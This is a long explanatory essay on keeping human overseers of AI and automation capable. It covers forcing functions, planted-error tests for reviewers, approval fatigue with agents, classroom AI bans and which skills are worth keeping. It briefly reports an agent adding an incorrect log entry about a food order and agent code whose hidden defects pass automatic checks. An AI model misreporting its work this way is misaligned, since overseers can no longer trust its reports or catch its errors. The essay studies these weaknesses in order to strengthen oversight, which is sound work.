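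Unusual cases provide a third reason, since tests of an AI system consist mostly of ordinary ones. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can predict everything an AI agent might do, and that some of its mistakes are difficult or impossible to undo. A reviewer who makes a few needless corrections each month may still be worth having if she once stops the agent from deleting a hospital's records. An average that counts each mistake equally would understate her value. However, she has to recognise the dangerous action among hundreds of harmless ones, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

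Legitimacy is harder to weigh against accuracy because it concerns what people are owed. Many people think a defendant who may lose her freedom should be able to put her case to someone who can understand it and show mercy, and they might think so even if an algorithm made fewer mistakes. A judge may also release someone despite the algorithm's warning because he thinks the risk is worth taking, and accuracy scores can't settle that disagreement about values. But a defendant whom a judge wrongly detains against the algorithm's advice also suffers an injustice, and knowing that a human was responsible may not make it easier to bear. A court that keeps judges in the loop for legitimacy should therefore give them enough time and authority to change the outcome, and find out how many extra mistakes it is accepting in return.

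## Which ways of sharing the work keep people capable?

A reviewer with enough time and authority still has to recognise a bad decision, which takes attention and skill built up over years. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide or schedule work that might protect both. Most of the tests lasted no more than a few hours, so they provide better evidence about attention than about skill.

### Leaving the person part of the task

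One proposal is to have the machine provide information and leave the decision to the person. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments described earlier supports this, because automation was most likely to harm people's response to a failure once the machine began selecting the action.

In a 1999 study by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, thirty people did a simulated control task with different parts of the work automated, and the automation sometimes failed. When the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions, but after a failure they recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Letting the computer choose between options reduced people's workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but raised performance only slightly.

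So a person who still makes the decisions isn't necessarily ready to take over when the software fails. A library analyst who chooses the plan for a report but never handles the figures may struggle to do so. Keeping part of the task also means giving up any speed and accuracy the machine would have added. That loss can be large where the machine decides better than people do, as the bail algorithm did compared with most of the judges who overruled it.

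### Handing the task back for a while

Adaptive automation changes the division of work over time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in 1996 with a simulated flight similar to the one in the complacency experiment described earlier. An automatic routine watched the engines, and for the first 40 minutes the volunteers were poor at noticing its failures. The researchers then gave the engine task back to some of them for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions. After the routine resumed, these volunteers caught significantly more of its failures than those who had automation throughout. The method also worked when the researchers returned the task only to volunteers who had been monitoring badly.

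The exercise took only ten minutes out of 90, but the experiment ended 40 minutes after the routine resumed, so it doesn't show how often a real workplace would have to repeat the exercise. Timing also matters, because a system that returns a task when the person is already busy creates the sudden workload that Bainbridge warned about.

### Committing to an answer first

Requiring people to write down their own answer before they see the machine's gives them something to compare it with. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can go on.

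Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

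Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI system's recommendations. In the 70-clinician trial described earlier, clinicians who gave their own opinion first did no better than those who saw the AI's first.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to longer pieces of work. They had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Three of the five tasks contained a deliberate error. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. A control group had no prompts.

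People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who considered changes to the plan, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, but these results give little reason to expect it to work better than no prompt. Doing both exercises got the highest helpfulness ratings but did not measurably improve people's judgement.

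Writing a full answer before seeing the AI's also means doing the whole task, which cancels the time saved. Instead of writing the whole program first, a programmer could write down something smaller, such as what the program should do with an empty file. The library analyst could write down how much she thinks visits have fallen before opening the draft. If she guessed 5%, a reported fall of 40% would be hard to overlook.

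### Practice with the machine off

None of these methods gives people much practice at the task itself. Airlines' hand-flying policies are the best-known attempt to provide it, but people in other fields also have skills they rarely use. In a trial of resuscitation training that Anderson and colleagues published in 2019, 58% of people who practised every month could perform excellent resuscitation after a year, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% of those who practised every six months and 15% of those who practised once a year. No machine had taken over their task, so the trial is evidence about how often to practise rather than about how to recover skills that automation has eroded.

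People may need a lot of practice to keep their skills. In the earlier model, which uses invented numbers, working by hand one day a week would keep skill at only 0.43, and keeping it at 0.75 would take half the week. Well-designed exercises should be more effective, because they can present many difficult cases in an hour and show people what they missed.

That feedback may matter as much as the hours of unaided practice. The Polish endoscopists did almost half of their procedures without AI and still found fewer adenomas than before it was introduced. If they were searching less carefully, they would need someone to track what they found, as well as more days without AI.

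Practice takes working time and can harm the people whose cases are used. Practising on old cases avoids that harm. A radiologist could read last year's scans without AI, then compare her answers with what later tests showed. This would also measure her unaided performance, which most employers otherwise never see.

Tsim and colleagues propose deciding, task by task, how much AI may do for trainee doctors. AI could take over work that doesn't require the trainee's judgement, and support work in which the trainee still does the reasoning. A human expert would teach the tasks that are off limits to AI, either because they need human judgement or because the trainee would lose too much by not doing them. The framework has not yet been tested in a trial. It also relies on trainees to judge what they can do, and almost all of the first-year medical students in a study that Tsim and colleagues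 cite overestimated themselves, so a supervisor may have to sort the tasks at first.

### Planting errors

Airport security staff look at thousands of X-ray images of luggage and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use software that adds pictures of weapons to images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the fake weapon.

In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching for tools in artificial images of luggage missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything become quick to answer "no". In later experiments, the same laboratory reduced such misses by inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Frequent targets make people readier to answer "yes", but this also produces more false alarms, which take time to resolve.

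An employer could do the same with AI output by planting known errors in the work a reviewer checks. The share she caught would show whether she was checking properly, which her approval rate does not. A precise estimate would take many planted errors, though. If she caught 14 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. She might also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones, and someone would have to remove every planted error she missed.

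*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the people who review AI agents' work at the leading AI companies by planting flaws in that work. It reports that no company has run a comparable test, or at least none has shared one publicly.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, gathers many of these ideas into a programme for AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who relies on an agent has fewer reasons to look for evidence, consider alternatives or do the underlying task. The skills needed to catch the agent's mistakes then fade, and the person approves more of its work on trust. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that companies can't just add a person to a finished system and call it safe. They want companies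 to take that person's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities.

They ask developers to:

- pause the agent at high-stakes moments and ask the user, for example, what assumption an approval depends on
- limit what the agent may do without permission, so that requests reach people only when they need human judgement
- group related changes for review, and let software check whatever needs no judgement
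- build displays that help users regain awareness of what the agent has done and is about to do

Employers would have to:

- schedule breaks and shifts, and rotate people between work with and without AI
- train people to notice their own fatigue and to recognise typical AI errors
- have staff regularly do the underlying task unaided
- choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving the output, and stop rewarding them for volume

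Mitchell and colleagues would also monitor the overseers. If someone's reviews keep getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if they miss planted errors, they may need a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop working once people aim for it. For example, a reviewer judged on reading time could leave the page open without reading it.

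The central claim goes further than its evidence, which mostly comes from people who let a machine do the work rather than oversee it attentively. A programmer who questions an agent about its code may learn something, as the two best scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment apparently did. The claim is more convincing for people who mostly click "approve".

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The distinction is fair, but their argument also relies on users' own reports and on the small essay-writing study of brain activity. Anthropic's finding that longer-standing users of Claude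 give fewer bare instructions offers some support for the view that users will adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better tools and clearer explanations to solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can increase unjustified trust and that no display can fix an exhausting shift. *AI Watchdog* cites research that fits this view. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

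The last objection is that better-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will produce it, because people often prefer confident answers that discourage checking. But they don't address the possibility that human review will stop helping before AI is perfect. Once the machine is good enough, a reviewer can lower accuracy, as the arithmetic of overruling above shows.

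### What tests with agents have found

The paper includes no experiment, but other researchers have tested some of the measures for developers. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. The agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put much of their effort into planning, and this result supports that habit. It doesn't support relying on developers to step in later.

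Better displays have so far saved time without improving accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. In 16 of 31 completed attempts, the person and the agent got the task wrong. One participant believed an incorrect log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the basket contained only two.

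Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations). Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer (0.85). The test was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a reason for companies to test such displays before assuming they help.

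In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, visibly failed, or had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. One person in an earlier set of interviews recalled that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it". Automatic checks that turn hidden defects into visible failures may therefore help more than reminders to pay attention.

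Some products already vary how much they interrupt users. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some risky tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The same report notes that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

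*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, leaves for future research the hypothesis that people review approval requests less closely as the number in a session grows. It also leaves open whether showing an action's likely effects would improve people's decisions or only make them more confident. The evidence for measures employers could take, such as rotation and fatigue training, still comes mainly from research into other kinds of work.

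### Taking AI out of classrooms

A blunter method is to ban pupils from using AI. In September 2026, New York City banned generative AI for pupils from its youngest classes through 8th grade, when they are about 14. The ban lasts one school year and affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It has exceptions for pupils with disabilities, those learning English and those in career programmes such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

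Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in supervised trials of approved tools. One tool coaches them through maths problems and prompts them to explain their reasoning, for no more than 20 minutes a week. It is more like the guided tutors described earlier than an open chatbot.

On the same day, Los Angeles went further and barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for the school year, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. K-12 Dive reports that students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on responsible use. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

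New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that the only studies he had seen showing benefits for elementary or middle school pupils came from companies that stand to profit (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). The trial in Sierra Leone falls into that category, since Google helped to run it. But much of the evidence of harm comes from older students and adults, including the Turkish trial, which took place in a high school. For younger children, the ban is more a precaution than a response to demonstrated harm, and it also removes any tutor that would have helped them.

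Bans are also hard to enforce. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that a ban is technically very difficult because so many digital tools now include AI. Days before New York's term began, schools still didn't know exactly which tools the policy covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). A rule for school devices also doesn't stop pupils from getting their homework from a chatbot at home.

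New York has asked a group of students, parents, teachers and experts to assess the policy and publish recommendations. They will find it hard to isolate the ban's effect, because it started for all younger pupils at once and came with new limits on screen time. The city could learn more by lifting the ban at randomly chosen schools first, then testing pupils at all schools without letting them use AI.

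### Paying for a benefit that rarely shows

An obstacle to all these measures is that they inconvenience workers every day and cost employers money every month, while much of the benefit appears only when something fails. Two hours of unaided practice would take up 1.25% of a 160-hour working month. If the machine then fails, the practice reduces the company's loss, but nobody sees how large the loss would otherwise have been. If the worker has moved to a competitor by then, the employer may not get even that benefit.

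Workers have reasons to resist too. One person Ghosh and colleagues interviewed complained that a prompt had "interrupted my thought process". Most of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload had fallen. The study recommends that managers count supervision as work and leave time for it. Otherwise, a developer who reviews carefully will look slower than one who doesn't.

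A legal requirement would impose the same cost on competing firms, but it would have to require the right thing. If it only required a person to approve each decision, reviewers could easily comply without thinking. Requiring them to catch a certain share of planted errors would make that harder, and managers could see the results before anything went wrong.

Companies can also reduce the friction by keeping it only for actions that are hard to undo. Suppose a developer's agent asks for permission 200 times a day and each request takes half a minute to read properly. Reading them all would take 100 minutes a day, which few people will keep up. If the agent can reverse all but five of those actions, the developer could spend two minutes on each of the five and let the rest go ahead, keeping a saved version to return to. Her approvals would then take ten minutes a day, though she would still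 have to notice when one of the other 195 actions needed undoing.

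## Which skills are worth keeping when the machine does the work better?

Practice takes time, so nobody can keep every skill that a machine takes over. Few people can still shoe a horse or work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone else misses these skills. It is less clear whether people can give up reasoning and judgement as easily.

### The case for letting skills go

People gave up skills by relying on each other long before they relied on machines. Someone who buys bread can forget how to bake and spend the time learning to repair clocks. If everyone in a town baked their own bread, the bread would be worse and nobody would repair the clocks. Relying on a good machine frees up time in the same way, and often costs less than paying another person.

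Complaints about this bargain are also old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 370 BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. He was probably right about memory, since few people now learn long poems by heart. But a reader can compare far more texts than anyone could memorise, and the warning itself survives because Plato wrote it down. The point about seeming wise is the stronger objection today, because a person can still hand over an excellent text without understanding it.

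Pocket calculators provide better evidence than writing, which is a convenient example for defenders of new tools because it turned out well. Researchers could test pupils with and without calculators, and in 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of their use in schools. Pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally did no worse with pencil and paper, and average pupils often did better. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills.

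Aimee Ellington pooled 53 studies for her dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), and 54 for an article in 2003. The article reports that pupils' calculation and problem-solving improved when they could use calculators in tests as well as lessons. When they couldn't use them in tests, results were mixed, but calculators had not held pupils back. Dessart supervised the dissertation and Ellington followed Hembree's methods, so her work could share weaknesses with theirs. But an earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, also found that gains in calculation were clearest when tests allowed calculators, and found little evidence that calculators helped pupils understand concepts.

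These results support using calculators in class, but they are weaker evidence for giving up arithmetic, because the pupils were still learning to do it by hand. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to divide, whereas a chatbot can solve the whole problem. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article from December 2025, accepts the comparison with calculators when people use AI to carry out a procedure or look something up, but argues that it is misleading when AI does the reasoning that combines evidence into a conclusion.

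### Tools as part of the mind

Some philosophers question whether people who hand mental work to a tool are thinking any less. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They therefore turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside.

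Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up a museum's address in his notebook and walks there, while Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers think both of them believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before Otto looked it up and Inga recalled it. They count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he nearly always consults it, can get at it easily and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also judged each entry true when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is essential.

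Otto could lose his notebook, but Clark and Chalmers reply that brains also fail people, such as when they are drunk. A resource only has to be generally available when the person needs it. On this view, someone who always carries a calculator has not really lost the ability to divide.

A chatbot fits these conditions less well than a notebook. Most of its answers are new to the user, who can't have judged them true beforehand. The requirement of automatic acceptance is a bigger problem, because a supervisor who accepted an AI system's output automatically would be complacent. Otto can risk trusting his notebook this way because he wrote the entries himself, but they could still be wrong. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who walks to 51st Street because he once wrote down the wrong street.

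Clark has since applied the idea to AI, and said in an interview quoted by Downes (2025) that he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI. According to New Scientist, he regards such extension as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people become vulnerable if the services fail, for instance in a power cut.

His theory makes that worry more serious. If a tool is part of someone's mind, losing it is like losing part of the brain, and a company that changes the tool also alters part of its customers' minds. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* objects that the phones people think with belong to companies that monitor them and have interests of their own, whereas nobody else profits from what Otto reads in his notebook.

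The theory also doesn't determine which skills to keep. Otto relies on his notebook because his memory is failing, but Inga has no such reason to let hers go. A person and a tool can think well together while the person contributes very little. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, start from the same theory and still warn that AI may reduce students' mental activity.

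In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) treat AI as part of the self. They accept that earlier tools mostly reorganised mental work rather than weakening it, but they see the danger in handing the evaluation of evidence to AI without any rules for doing so. They suggest requiring AI systems to provide reasons, varied sources and signs of uncertainty, but they don't test whether this would keep people's judgement sharp.

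### What people lose besides the output

The American writer Nicholas Carr argues in *The Glass Cage* (2014) that skilled effort is part of a good life, not just a means of getting things done. He draws on research by the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, in which workers carried pagers and, at each beep, recorded what they were doing and how they felt. They were absorbed in something challenging more often at work than in their free time, yet at work they were more likely to wish they were doing something else. Carr concludes that people may hand over to machines tasks they would have been happier doing themselves.

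This is a reason to keep challenging work, but it doesn't apply to every skill. Someone who spends the day copying addresses from one form to another probably loses little when software takes over, especially if their next job is harder. In Big Think's *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that the core value of work is achievement, which means meeting a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end.

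Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how far the person brought it about other than by luck, how much effort or training it took, and how freely the person acted. Automation can reduce all of these except freedom. A driver who follows an app's route, for example, no longer has to work out the way. Danaher and Nyholm write that automation tends to "sever the causal connection" between people's activity and the result. Supervisors keep more of the credit because they set the plan, but they can lose some too. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo could not claim its winning moves as their own, because the program had learned them by itself.

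Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that losing some achievements does not mean people will achieve less overall. Automation can also make new achievements possible, and Danaher and Nyholm do not show that the losses will be larger. Scripter shares their concern about warehouse workers who must follow an algorithm's route, but thinks these workers mainly lose autonomy. This seems right, since choosing a route between shelves is a minor achievement at most.

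Danaher welcomes much automation. His article *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017) gives reasons to embrace a life without jobs. According to IEET's *Automation and Utopia is now available*, he argues in a later book that people should hasten the automation of work because most work is bad for most people. But he worries about automation that spreads to the rest of life. His argument therefore supports keeping some room for achievement, but not keeping any particular skill.

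People could still achieve things by practising skills they no longer need. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still play. Danaher and Nyholm allow that a result can count as an achievement even if it has no wider use, so by their account a chess player who trains hard and wins a game has achieved something. Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo overtook them. But Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later because being the best human player no longer put him at the top.

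Choosing to practise a skill also can't make a person needed. A doctor could go on diagnosing old cases for pleasure after a machine took over her clinic, but no patient would depend on her. And people can choose only among skills they have had a chance to learn, so someone would still have to teach those skills to beginners.

Moral judgement is the hardest skill to keep up as a hobby. Brian Patrick Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea in 2015. She argues that people learn to act well much as they learn a craft, by doing it repeatedly and seeing the results. A nurse learns to comfort frightened patients by looking after them, and would have less chance to learn if a robot did the caring. Vallor doesn't reject care robots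 altogether, since one that lifted patients could leave the nurse with more energy to comfort them.

Invented dilemmas are a poor substitute for this practice because nobody is hurt by a bad answer. Society also can't leave moral judgement to a few enthusiasts, as it can with chess, because everyone has to decide how to treat other people. But for the same reason, automation is unlikely to remove all the practice. An official who lets an algorithm decide benefit claims still has to be fair to her colleagues and children. Vallor's argument doesn't show how much of that fairness would carry over to a difficult benefit claim.

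### Four tests for a skill

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any skill:

- If the machine failed, would someone need the skill sooner than they could relearn it?
- Do people need it to check the machine's work?
- Is it a step towards another skill that people still need?
- Do people value exercising it?

Answering yes to any of these questions is a reason to keep the skill, but not everyone necessarily needs to keep it. When other people's safety depends on a skill, an employer or regulator has reason to require practice and pay for it. If the only reason to keep a skill is that people enjoy it, they can keep it up themselves.

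| Skill | Needed sooner than people could relearn it? | Needed to check the machine? | A step towards another skill? | Valued for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | No | No, an estimate is usually enough | Perhaps, for children | By few people |
| Hand-flying | Yes, for pilots | Partly | Partly | By many pilots |
| Reading a map | At sea or in the wild, but rarely in town | Yes, where a wrong route is dangerous | Yes, for planning routes | By many walkers and sailors |
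| Writing an argument | Rarely | Probably | Yes | By many people |

Most adults can safely forget how to do long division, because they could relearn it in an afternoon and would seldom need it urgently if a calculator broke. To check a calculator's answer, they need only a rough estimate. If someone means to divide 7,488 by 24 but types 2.4, the calculator shows 3,120. Rounding the numbers to 7,500 and 25 gives about 300, so the answer is clearly ten times too big. This check requires simple arithmetic and an understanding of division, so those are worth keeping. Children may have more reason to learn the written method, because it gives them practice with numbers and they may later use a similar method to divide algebraic expressions. The fourth-grade result is also a reason to be careful with calculators while pupils are learning the basics.

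Pilots can't relearn hand-flying in the few minutes the Air France crew had. Practice at the controls also teaches pilots what speed to expect from a given pitch and power, which helps them spot a false reading. But it would not have helped the Asiana crew know which mode their autothrottle was in. The tests also apply to parts of a skill. The Boeing pilots in the simulator, for example, would have gained more from practising navigation than steering. If airliners ever stopped relying on pilots as a fallback, most of the reason for requiring this practice would disappear.

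Whether people need to read a map depends on where they are going. Heavy GPS users don't seem clearly worse at reaching a destination, and a driver lost in a city can ask for help. But a hiker whose phone dies in fog has no time to learn how contour lines work, and a ship's officer far from land can't notice a false position without knowing how to check it against other evidence. So it makes sense to require map reading of mountain guides and ships' officers, and to let most drivers decide for themselves.

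People rarely need to write an argument urgently, but relearning how would take much longer than an afternoon. The skill also seems useful for checking AI output. To judge an AI-written case for closing a branch, the library analyst has to notice that it never considers shorter opening hours. She would also need to think of such alternatives if she wrote the case herself. But practice at criticising other people's arguments might be enough, since jurors weigh arguments without writing any.

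A better reason to keep writing is that it can be a way of thinking, rather than the replacement for thought that Thamus feared. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. If someone like her asked a chatbot for the finished essay, she would miss that thinking. This doesn't give her a reason to write everything herself, though. She already knows what she thinks about a parcel that arrived late, so she loses little if AI writes the complaint.
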